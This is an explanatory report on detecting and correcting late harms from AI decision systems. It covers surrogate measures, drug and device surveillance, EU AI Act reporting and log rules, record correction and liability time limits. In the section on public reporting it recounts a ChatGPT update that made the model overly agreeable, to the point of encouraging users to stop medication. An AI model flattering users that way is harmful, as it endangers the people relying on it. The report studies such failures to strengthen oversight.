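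Suppose that in older loans, 40% of borrowers who missed an early payment defaulted within five years, compared with 5% of the others. If 10% of borrowers miss an early payment, the expected default rate is 8.5%. A new scoring model that cuts early missed payments to 8% should lower the default rate to 7.8%.

Events after an early payment can affect whether a borrower defaults. Borrowers lose jobs or fall ill, interest rates rise, and lenders offer easier terms to people who fall behind. The link between early payments and default learned from loans with fixed payments may not hold for loans whose payments jump after two years, when many lenders' performance windows have already ended.

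A lender can test whether early payments predict defaults by taking only the payment data it had in, say, 2018, predicting later defaults from it, and comparing the predictions with what happened. It should repeat the test for different loan types, scoring models and economic conditions. Even a surrogate that passes all these tests applies only to people who received loans, unless the lender also approved some applicants at random.

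### Proxy labels

A *proxy label* replaces the correct answer in each case with something easier to obtain, and it can mislead even when there is no delay. Mondal and Bhardwaj's examples of deployment failures include using healthcare costs to measure medical need. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a widely used US algorithm measured need this way. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores than their health justified. Because it predicted costs accurately, a test against costs would not have found the problem.

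Hospitals that want to check imaging AI often have thousands of scans but no list of correct diagnoses. They can have a language model extract a label from each radiologist's report, such as "lung cancer suspected" or "no sign of cancer", then compare the imaging AI's results with these labels. This is fast and cheap, but it only measures how well the AI agrees with the reports.

Suppose 200 of 10,000 scans show a cancer, and radiologists reported 160 of those 200. One AI system finds 150 of the 160 and none of the 40 that the radiologists missed. A second system finds 140 of the 160 and 30 of the 40 missed cancers.

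| | Cancers found, judged by reports | Cancers actually found |
|---|---|---|
| First system | 150 of 160 (94%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Second system | 140 of 160 (88%) | 170 of 200 (85%) |

The reports make the worse system look better. They also turn the second system's 30 most valuable findings into false alarms.

The language model also makes mistakes. It may misread "cannot exclude a tumour", or mistake a description of an old scan for a new finding. If it wrongly labelled 1% of the 9,840 reports without cancer as cancer, it would add about 98 false cancer labels to the 160 correct ones. An imaging system that found every reported cancer and raised no false alarms would then appear to catch only 62% of cancers.

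Hospitals can correct much of this second kind of error by having people read a random sample of the reports. If the language model labels 2.6% of all reports as cancer, and the sample shows that it overstates the rate by 1 percentage point, the corrected rate is 1.6%. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference uses this principle. But this correction can't recover the cancers the radiologists missed, because the people checking the labels read the same reports. To find those, hospitals need evidence from outside the reports, such as biopsies, later scans, cancer registries or a fresh reading of the images.

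If the radiologists saw the AI's output before they wrote their reports, they may have repeated its mistakes. Comparing the AI's output with those reports would then count the mistakes as correct answers.

### When developers optimise the surrogate

The most common objection to surrogates is that they stop being useful once developers try to improve their scores on them, an effect known as Goodhart's law. The lender in the earlier example could let every borrower skip payments for the first six months. If this cut early missed payments to 2%, the old formula would predict a default rate of 5.7% instead of 8.5%, even though nobody had become more likely to repay.

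Sigerson and colleagues describe the temptation to send notifications every seven days because activity on day seven had previously predicted activity on day 60. They also cite a Facebook experiment that removed the ranking rules against clickbait and low-quality advertising sites for some users. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

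Using several surrogates makes this kind of gaming harder. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advert judged by clicks. A misleading advert can attract many clicks from people who don't want the product, but they will probably leave the website quickly. Measuring the time they spend there as well reduces the error. Similarly, the lender could track borrowers' other debts and the first payments after the holiday. But several surrogates help only if they cover different routes to the outcome. Ten measures of a medical note's accuracy, for example, would not detect a change in how carefully the doctor thinks.

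Developers can also check periodically whether the surrogate still predicts the outcome. The platform experts considered even a few long experiments very valuable for this, and thought that surrogates learned from one kind of change could mislead when applied to another. A lender can repeat the check every year on loans that have just reached the end of their performance window. But if the outcome takes ten years to appear, a check completed in 2026 would show whether the surrogate worked for systems in use around 2016. Developers would have had a decade since then to learn how to improve the surrogate without improving the outcome.

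## What does surveillance after release catch, and how late?

Like AI pilots, drug trials are often too small or too short to reveal rare or late harms, so medicines regulators keep collecting evidence after a drug goes on sale. Many countries set up such post-market surveillance in the 1960s, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Most proposals for monitoring AI are based partly on it.

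### Voluntary reports

In the United States, any doctor or patient can report a suspected drug reaction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and drug companies must pass on the reports they receive. Because the person reporting doesn't have to prove that the drug caused the reaction, the system is cheap to run and can pick up reactions that nobody was looking for. But most reactions never reach it. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported.

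The database also does not show how many people took each drug, so analysts cannot calculate how often a reaction occurs. Instead, they look for *disproportionate reporting*, where a reaction makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports. Suppose a database holds 200,000 reports, 1,000 of them about drug A.

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
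| All other drugs | 1,990 | 197,010 | 199,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 3% of the reports about drug A and 1% of the reports about other drugs. The *proportional reporting ratio* is 3% / 1% = 3, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 4.3. Analysts often investigate further if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test suggests that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

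Drug A can have a ratio of 3 without tripling the risk of liver failure, because doctors may prescribe it to people who already have liver disease, or a news story may have prompted a wave of reports. The method can also miss a dangerous drug. If drug A doubled the rate of every reaction, each reaction's share of drug A's reports would stay the same and no ratio would rise.

### Registries and searches of health records

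A registry lists everyone who has a certain implant or disease and records what happens to them, which provides the missing denominator. In 2007, Australia's joint replacement registry found that surgeons were replacing one type of metal hip, the ASR, unusually often. Each surgeon had seen only a few failures, but the registry could compare the ASR's failure rate with that of other hips. The manufacturer recalled the ASR worldwide in 2010.

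Regulators can also search records that hospitals and insurers already keep, as the FDA does through a network called Sentinel. The FDA sends the same program to each participating organisation, which runs it on its own data and returns the counts. Analysts can then compare people who took a drug with similar people who took a different drug, without waiting for anyone to suspect a problem. Sentinel works for drugs because pharmacy bills show who received which drug and when.

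### How long drug problems take to emerge

New safety problems are common after a drug is approved. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, cites a study of boxed warnings, the most serious kind the FDA puts on a drug's label. Half of the new warnings came within seven years of the drug's launch. The study estimated that a drug had a 20% chance of getting such a warning or leaving the market within 25 years. The review also cites a study which found that about a third of new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 needed a significant safety action after approval.

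The share is higher for some groups of drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that the FDA took safety action on 36 of the 52 new cancer drugs (69%) that it had approved early, on limited evidence, between 2011 and 2020. The first action came after a median of 2.2 years. Most actions were new warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of drugs for rare diseases, also found that 69% had a safety-related label change, over a median of 6.7 years. Only 14.5% had a serious one, on average four years after approval.

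Withdrawals are much rarer. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that 22 of the 528 new drugs Canada approved from 1990 to 2009 (4.2%) were withdrawn, 19 of them for safety reasons.

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* reports the longest delays, with drugs often withdrawn years after a reaction was first reported. The median time from launch was eight years to the first published report of a reaction and 18 years to the first withdrawal. For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were four and ten years.

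The study also found that delays tended to be shorter for newer drugs, but part of this trend may be an illusion, because long delays for recent drugs could not yet be in the data. The same effect will make it look as if faults in recent AI systems are found quickly.

### Diethylstilbestrol and a rare cancer

From the 1940s, doctors gave millions of pregnant women diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that was supposed to prevent miscarriage. In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston saw several young women with adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer almost unknown at their age. One patient's mother asked whether the DES she had taken during pregnancy could be the cause.

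Arthur Herbst and two colleagues compared eight cancer patients, aged 15 to 22, with women born in the same hospitals within a few days of them, four for each patient. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, and none of the other 32 mothers had. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance that the one mother who took it in each of those seven groups of five would always be the patient's is (1/5)^7, or about one in 78,000.

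The study appeared in April 1971, and that November the FDA told doctors not to give DES to pregnant women. The harm still took 20 years or more to discover, because the daughters of women who took DES had to grow up before the cancer appeared. Eight patients were then enough to reveal the link, since almost nobody that young got this cancer for any other reason.

DES also caused more common harms, which took longer to establish. In 2011 Robert Hoover and colleagues reported that 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility, compared with 16% of unexposed women. The cancer was much rarer, affecting about one exposed daughter in 1,000, but infertility has many causes, so eight infertile women in Boston would not have made anyone suspect a drug their mothers had taken. Researchers could measure the effect largely because the cancer had already led them to trace and follow the daughters.

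### Rofecoxib and common heart attacks

Merck launched the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in 1999. In a trial published the next year, patients on rofecoxib had several times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, which the trial could not test because it had no placebo group. The company withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo.

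Among 10,000 such patients taking rofecoxib for a year, about 150 would have had one of these events, and 78 of them would have had one without the drug. Nothing about an individual heart attack shows whether it is one of the extra 72. A doctor whose 65-year-old arthritis patient had a heart attack had little reason to report it as a drug reaction, and even many such reports would have proved little.

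Comparing large groups did show the harm. David Graham and colleagues compared users of different painkillers, using the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health insurer and hospital group. In 2005 they estimated that rofecoxib had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007, partly in response to this case, Congress ordered the FDA to build the system that became Sentinel.

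### Which of the two AI harms resemble

Most late harm from AI probably resembles the heart attacks, in that it adds to harms that also have other causes. Lenders refused loans, radiologists missed tumours and judges passed long sentences before AI existed, and they still do. If a program made wrongful refusals of loans 20% more common, no refused applicant could tell whether they would have been refused without it.

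A few AI errors are as distinctive as the DES cancer. Language models sometimes cite court cases that do not exist, which lawyers working without AI almost never did, so a judge who can't find a cited case has good reason to suspect AI. A medical note that records a physical examination during a telephone call is similar. People notice such errors quickly and report them, so any collection of reports will overrepresent them, and readers may conclude that AI harms are mostly strange and easy to spot.

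Software has one advantage over drugs in that people can inspect it and run it again. The Dutch inspectors found OxRec's swapped formulas by reading the code, without counting reoffences. This kind of inspection finds programming faults, but it would miss the harm done by a program that works as designed and makes doctors less careful.

To detect a harm like rofecoxib's, an evaluator has to compare people whose cases went through the system with similar people whose cases did not. For a rare harm, such as a few extra cancers found late because of an imaging program, the comparison needs tens of thousands of patients in each group. National health databases are large enough, but a patient's bill or record often does not show whether a particular program, let alone a particular version, read the scan.

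### Recalls and reports for AI medical devices

Surveillance of AI after release has its longest history in medical devices. In 2025 Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. They linked 60 of these devices to 182 recalls. The most common cause was errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

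This shows that some faults surface quickly, but it is weak evidence that most do. Many of the devices had been on the market for only a year or two, so a late recall could not yet have happened. A recall also requires someone to notice the fault, which could take years if the fault is that the device misses tumours.

Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, usually within 30 days of learning of them. Boris Babic and colleagues searched for such reports about AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023 and found fewer than 1,000, nearly all of them about a handful of products. The scarcity of reports about the hundreds of other devices is more likely because the reporting system was designed for equipment that breaks than because those devices are very safe. If software is less accurate for one hospital's patients, there may be no identifiable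 malfunction, and the doctor who followed its advice may regard the mistake as their own.

Reports can be hard to interpret even when there are many. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and injuries involving a navigation system for sinus surgery since its maker added AI in 2021. The FDA had received eight in the roughly three years before. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but surgeons may also have used the system more often, and lawsuits may have encouraged reporting.

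In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect a decline as patients or medical practice change. The request does not require anyone to monitor these devices. Makers can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future updates in advance, and that plan can include monitoring. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance so that less of the software that advises doctors is actively regulated as a device, which makes problems with that software less likely to appear in the device reports.

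### Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers AI used by courts, lenders and employers as well as AI in medical products. It places most duties on the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An institution that uses the system is a *deployer*.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the data may come from deployers or other sources, and providers must use them to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data from law enforcement authorities, so some evidence about policing tools may remain unavailable.

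Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities. These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably contributed to an incident, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which affects people in several countries.

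Under Article 73 of the AI Act, medical device makers need to report only fundamental-rights incidents, because separate device law covers injuries.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* gave August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and criminal justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement covers the chapter that classifies systems as high-risk. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, but they have no high-risk systems to cover until that classification applies. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, gives the same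 two dates for the reporting duty.

Many older systems will stay outside the rules for longer. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption depends on when the first copy went on sale, so a bank could start using an older credit model in 2029 without triggering the duties. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first rules apply, to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

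### A harm found ten years later

These articles would probably miss most harms that another institution discovers a decade later. Suppose a probation service relies on a faulty risk score in 2028, and lawyers preparing an appeal find the error in 2038. The incident would still be reportable, because the deadlines run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of it. But the lawyers are neither, so the Act does not require them to tell anyone.

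A provider that learns of a single case might not have to report it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers harm that a system causes indirectly, such as when a doctor acts on a misread scan or a lender refuses a loan because of a wrong credit score. However, it would limit fundamental-rights reports to infringements that significantly affect people's rights "on a large scale". One person's wrongful detention might not qualify, though a fault that had affected thousands of people probably would. Late harms often come to light one at a time, so the first case is the most likely to go unreported, even though reporting it could prompt a wider search.

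Monitoring under Article 72 lasts only for the lifetime of the system, which may be much shorter than the time its errors take to surface. If the probation service had retired the tool in 2031, nobody would still be collecting data on it in 2038. While the tool was in use, the provider would have had to check its performance, but Article 72 does not explicitly require anyone to follow what happened to the people it scored.

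The time limit for imposing fines may also run out. The EU's AI Office directly supervises certain systems, including many that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The office can no longer impose a fine once five years have passed since the infringement ended. If a company withdrew a non-compliant version in 2030, the office could not fine it for that version in 2038, although a new failure to report might count as a separate infringement.

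The draft guidance does address the likely problem of a provider that no longer exists. If a deployer finds a serious incident and can't reach the provider, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. This helps only if the deployer itself discovers the harm. It is also uncertain whether the Act covers newer kinds of incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

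### Reports from the public

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which people affected by a particular AI product report their bad experiences directly. The organisation running the system combines the reports over time and acts if a pattern appears. A hospital could collect reports from staff about its AI scribe and discover that the scribe tends to make mistakes with drugs that patients take on a schedule. A charity could collect reports from people whom a bank had refused and look for signs of discrimination.

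This differs from existing incident databases, which mostly collect news stories about any AI system. Counting those stories shows roughly how often journalists covered each kind of problem, but gives little information about how a specific product behaves.

Dai and colleagues begin with a case in which informal reports worked. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained online that it had become too agreeable, even encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. The researchers point out that this problem was unusually easy to share because it affected many users and produced funny or alarming screenshots. A flaw that affects a small group and produces less striking examples would attract much less attention.

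Individual reports are less promising for detecting late harm because they depend on someone noticing that something went wrong and knowing which product to blame. A hospital worker can compare an AI scribe's note with a conversation from that morning, but a patient who discovers a false diagnosis ten years later may not know that software wrote the note.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose a government-run system with two levels. Companies would have to report a narrow set of very severe events, while reports of less serious problems would be voluntary. They argue that a broader duty could discourage participation or leave regulators with too many poor reports to handle. That concern is reasonable, since the US credit regulator has struggled with bulk complaints. But severity is hard to judge early. A false diabetes entry, for example, looks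 minor on the day a scribe writes it. Many late harms would therefore start out in the voluntary group, where reporting is weakest.

### Counts without exposure data

Critics of incident reporting say that a count of harms means little without *exposure data*, a record of how often people used the system. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this argument about self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. US rules require companies to report certain crashes, but a company whose cars drive more miles can report more crashes even if its cars are safer. Some reports are also duplicates or contain unverified information.

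Suppose two AI scribes have been in use for a year.

| | Scribe A | Scribe B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of harm | 40 | 10 |
| Visits recorded | 2,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Reports per 100,000 visits | 2 | 10 |
| Share of harms that anyone reports | 5% | 25% |
| Actual harms per 100,000 visits | 40 | 40 |

Scribes A and B are equally harmful, but scribe A has four times as many reports and one-fifth as many reports per visit. The rates per visit differ because scribe B's users report a much larger share of the harms. An evaluator therefore needs exposure data and also has to know how complete the reports are, which usually requires a random audit. For recent cases, the evaluator also has to correct for reporting delay.

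Lin and colleagues discuss a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with estimates for human drivers. Such a comparison has to match the roads and driving conditions as well as the mileage. The study also relied on Waymo's own data. Lin and colleagues do not think this invalidates the results, but they want companies to disclose their methods and let others repeat the analysis where possible.

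Exposure should be easier to measure for AI than for many other products, since software can count every use. Regulators could require providers to publish how often customers used each version and for what purpose. Without these figures, reports can show that a problem exists and suggest where to look, but they cannot show how common it is or which product is safer.

Investigators can also follow up a suspicion without knowing the total number of uses. The DES researchers did not know how many pregnant women had taken the drug, but they compared the patients with similar healthy women and checked which mothers had been exposed. An evaluator could similarly compare 200 patients whose cancer was found late with 800 similar patients whose cancer was found early, and check whether an AI system had read their earlier scans. This could show whether the system was linked to late diagnosis, but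 not how many patients it had harmed. The evaluator would need reliable records of AI use for only 1,000 people, but hospitals would have to have kept those records for several years.

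## Can an error be traced and corrected years later?

Suppose a lawyer in 2038 suspects that a faulty face recognition search led to a client's arrest in 2028. To find out what happened, the lawyer needs records of:

- the input, meaning the image the police searched with and the database of photographs as it stood that day
- the output, including every face on the list and its similarity score
- the version of the model and its settings, such as the lowest score at which a face appears on the list
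- the human decision, meaning who picked the client from the list and what else they checked
- the recipients, meaning every officer, prosecutor and agency that received the result

If the police kept only the client's name, the lawyer can't tell whether the program ranked someone else higher. If nobody recorded the version, the lawyer can't connect the search to a fault that engineers later found in that version.

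Several agencies may hold parts of this record. WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful arrest* (2026) describes how police obtained security footage from a McDonald's and sent it to neighbouring agencies. The Jacksonville sheriff's office ran it through a system that the Pinellas County sheriff's office maintains. The system returned the name and photograph of an innocent man, Robert Dillon. A lawyer who wanted the full history of that search might have to ask all three agencies.

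### Why a retired model may be impossible to rerun

An investigator who has the original input can easily rerun an old version of OxRec, because its developers published the formula, but may be unable to rerun an old commercial language model. A hospital or police force usually rents access to a model on someone else's computers, and loses that access when the developer retires the model. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. But a stored copy helps an investigator only if the company agrees to run it or a court orders it to.

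The model is also only one part of the product. An AI scribe also includes instructions, a template and speech recognition, and the supplier may change any of these without changing the model. A face recognition search depends on the database as well. If the police have added two million photographs since 2028, the same program may return a different list of possible matches for the same image.

Even an exact copy of a model can give different answers to the same request, because language models usually choose words partly at random. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab turned this randomness off and sent one model the same request 1,000 times. They still got 80 different answers, because the computer rounded numbers slightly differently depending on how many other requests it was handling. After they rewrote part of the code, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the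 model ran more slowly.

The saved output is the most important record, because rerunning the system may not reproduce what it produced in 2028. A working copy of the system is still useful for testing whether a fault affected other people. An institution can store a small scoring model for almost nothing. For a large hosted model, the contract could require the supplier to leave a working copy with an independent third party.

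### Six months for logs, ten years for documentation

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep logs. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The appliedAI Institute gives the same minimum for deployers. Technical documentation must be kept until ten years after the system goes on the market or into service, according to a guide by the software company Flux Point Studios.

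The documentation describes how the provider designed and tested the system, but not what the system produced about a particular person. Its ten-year retention period also starts when the system launches, not when the output is produced. Suppose a risk score tool goes on the market in January 2028 and wrongly scores a man in January 2034. The provider could delete the log in July 2034 and the documentation in January 2038. If the error were discovered after nine years, about the average time from conviction to exoneration in the United States, his lawyers would not start looking for these records until 2043.

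Six months is only a minimum, and a regulator could argue that a period suited to a court's purposes must be much longer. But the Act does not specify how many years, so providers will probably interpret it differently.

Some logs may also lack what an investigator needs. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition. *Record-Keeping*, a compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, summarises these contents as the times of use, the database, the input that led to a search and the people involved in oversight. The summary includes neither the model version nor the recipients.

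Other retention rules match the known delays before harms appear only a little better. US lenders must generally keep a consumer's loan application for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision, which covers a typical performance window but not a five-year car loan. English hospitals generally keep adult patients' records for eight years after treatment ends. That rule may preserve an AI scribe's note, but the recording that could prove the note wrong is often deleted within weeks. California's rule on police reports is better designed because it requires agencies to keep the first AI draft as long as the report.

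### The FBI's review of hair comparisons

Before DNA testing of hair became routine, forensic examiners compared hairs from crime scenes with a suspect's hair under a microscope. Hairs from different people can look alike, and nobody knew how often they do, so an examiner could say only that a hair might have come from the suspect.

Between 2009 and 2012, DNA evidence led courts in Washington, DC, to clear three men whose trials had included hair testimony from three different FBI examiners. One was Santae Tribble, convicted of murder in 1980. Tests on 13 hairs from a stocking that police had linked to the killer showed that none was his and that one came from a dog.

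In July 2012 the US Department of Justice announced a review of past cases involving hair comparison. The FBI carried it out with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis* puts the number of these cases at about 21,000. The FBI searched them for cases in which an examiner had linked a hair to the defendant. According to NACDL's *First Convictions Vacated as a Result of the Hair Microscopy Review Project*, the review covered cases up to the end of 1999 because the FBI had started adding DNA tests in 1996. The newest cases were therefore over 12 years old when the review began.

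The partners published their main results in April 2015, in the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015). The government had identified nearly 3,000 cases in which examiners might have written reports or testified, and the FBI had reviewed about 500. In 268 of these, an examiner's trial testimony had helped to incriminate the defendant, and in 257 (96%) of those 268 cases the testimony contained errors. At least 35 of the 268 defendants had received death sentences. The FBI found errors in 33 of those cases, but by then nine of the defendants had been executed and five had died on death row of other causes. By 2018 the FBI had found errors in 93% of 484 cases.

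These percentages measure how often examiners overstated their evidence, not how often they matched a hair to the wrong person. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) explains that the FBI counted three kinds of error: claiming that a hair came from the defendant, giving a probability without evidence, and citing the examiner's experience as proof of accuracy. Even when an examiner made one of these errors, the hair might still have been the defendant's. A 2002 study by Max Houck and Bruce Budowle gives a better idea of how often matches were wrong. They tested DNA from 80 hairs that FBI examiners had associated with a particular person and found that nine came from someone else.

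### Who heard about the hair review, and what it missed

In an earlier review of the FBI laboratory, from 1996 to 2004, a Justice Department task force sent its findings to prosecutors, and many defendants never heard about them, as the *Washington Post* reported in 2012. This time the results went to the defendant's current lawyer or, if there was none, the last known one. For a trial in 1980, that lawyer might have retired or died. Most of the affected defendants no longer had a lawyer and had no right to one at public expense, so the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers took on finding volunteers.

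A notice did not reopen a case either. Courts do not automatically reconsider convictions when experts discredit a forensic method (The Marshall Project, 2023). In federal cases, the Justice Department agreed not to object to missed deadlines, but most of the testimony had been in state courts, and each state could decide whether to do the same. The FBI also offered free DNA tests if a court ordered them or the prosecution asked, but these tests require surviving hairs.

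The review left much unexamined. Some transcripts were hard to obtain, and in cases with guilty pleas the FBI could check only the laboratory report. The biggest gap was state and local laboratories, which the review did not cover even though the FBI had trained several hundred of their examiners. The FBI urged the states to do their own reviews, but Cole and colleagues found that no more than 17 had done so by 2023 and that none had published results.

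Those laboratories matter because hair comparison contributed to at least 129 known wrongful convictions, and FBI examiners testified in only 19 of the 125 that Cole and colleagues analysed. State and local examiners exaggerated in 39% of the exoneration cases where they had linked a hair to the defendant. In the other 61%, their statements met the FBI's standard. The researchers lacked full transcripts for most cases, so these shares are uncertain. Even so, a state that copied the FBI's method would probably miss many wrongful convictions. A review of old face recognition searches could also miss them if reviewers checked only for officers who had called a "possible match" certain.

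The hair review was possible because courts and the FBI had kept transcripts and laboratory reports for decades. If they had followed a six-month retention rule, the reviewers would have had almost nothing to read.

### Correcting every copy

False records may stay in circulation even after someone finds the error and a court orders the records removed. In Jacksonville, sheriff's officers arrested an innocent father of two, whom journalists call Nick, on charges of soliciting a child online. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) reports that the lead officer relied on face recognition instead of investigating fully. The case cost Nick $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge later ordered the authorities to expunge the case from their records, but *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*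 (Payne, 2026) shows a police report that still existed after the order.

Florida law requires the arresting agency to forward such an order to any agencies it gave the record to. The order therefore reaches only the recipients that the agency has kept track of, and a website that copied the arrest earlier may never receive it. Dillon's mugshot similarly remained online after the authorities wiped his arrest record, according to the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties organisation that is helping him sue.

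For a correction to reach every copy, the institution that made the error needs a list of everyone it sent the record to, and each recipient needs a list of everyone it passed the record on to. The copies need a common reference number so that recipients can find the entry even if its wording has changed. Recipients also have to confirm that they made the correction. If ten organisations hold a copy and each independently has a 90% chance of correcting it, the chance that all ten do is about 35%.

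EU data protection law already requires an organisation to pass a correction on to everyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. In the United States, people can ask a credit reporting company to notify anyone who received their report in the previous six months of a correction, or in the previous two years if the report was for a job. Someone who finds an error after five years would have to contact any earlier recipients themselves.

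A false entry that has been deleted can return from an old backup or another organisation's copy, as happened with debts that Equifax had removed. To prevent this, the institution can keep a short, restricted note that the entry was false and check new data against it. Someone also has to review decisions that relied on the entry. If an insurer refused cover because of a false diabetes diagnosis, for example, correcting the diagnosis does not reverse the refusal.

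Corrections rarely reach people in similar cases. Prosecutors in Jacksonville keep a list of officers whose credibility in court is in doubt, but their spokesman told Webster-Bass that officers generally go on it for dishonesty or an arrest, not for mistakes. The lead officer in Nick's case is not on the list, so another defendant she identified with the same software would not learn about Nick from it.

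### Time limits on lawsuits

People who discover a harm late may no longer be able to sue. Many legal systems set two deadlines, one that starts when the person learns of the harm and another that expires after a fixed number of years, regardless of what the person knew. The fixed deadline is the bigger obstacle for late harm. Its defenders argue that witnesses forget, documents disappear, and companies and insurers need to know when a risk has ended. These concerns are reasonable, though good logs would make old software cases easier both to bring and to defend.

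The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly counts software as a product. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, while earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the new EU rules, a person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market. The limit is 25 years if someone could not sue in time because a personal injury was latent. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* describes latent injuries as those whose symptoms, according to medical evidence, emerge slowly.

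Suppose an AI system for reading scans goes on the market in January 2027 and misses a small tumour in 2035. The cancer makes the patient ill in 2039, two years after the normal ten-year limit. The patient can probably sue until January 2052 under the longer limit for latent injuries, though a court would have to agree that the injury was latent. An AI scribe launched on the same day puts a false diagnosis in another patient's record in 2030. That patient is soon injured by a drug they didn't need, but discovers the cause only in 2039. The three-year period for suing starts with that discovery, but the claim already expired in January 2037. The longer limit doesn't help this patient because it covers only injuries that appear late. If the scribe's maker had substantially modified it, the ten years would have started again for the modified version.

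The ten-year limit was already controversial under the old directive. EU Law Analysis (2025) discusses a case before the EU's Court of Justice on whether applying the limit to progressive illness violates the right to an effective remedy.

The new directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data. Purely financial losses, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves give a right to compensation under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses. A wrongly refused loan or a wrongful arrest would usually fall outside the directive too, unless it made the person ill, so the victim would have to rely on national law.

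A separate, proposed AI Liability Directive could have helped with some of these claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new proposal. In late October, members of the European Parliament were still divided over reviving such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

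Log retention matters for claims that the Product Liability Directive does cover. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. But the duty applies only to evidence at the company's disposal, so a company that lawfully deleted its logs after six months could argue it has nothing to disclose. The court may still presume a defect or its link to the damage if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely, but this could be hard to show without the logs.

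### The privacy case against long retention

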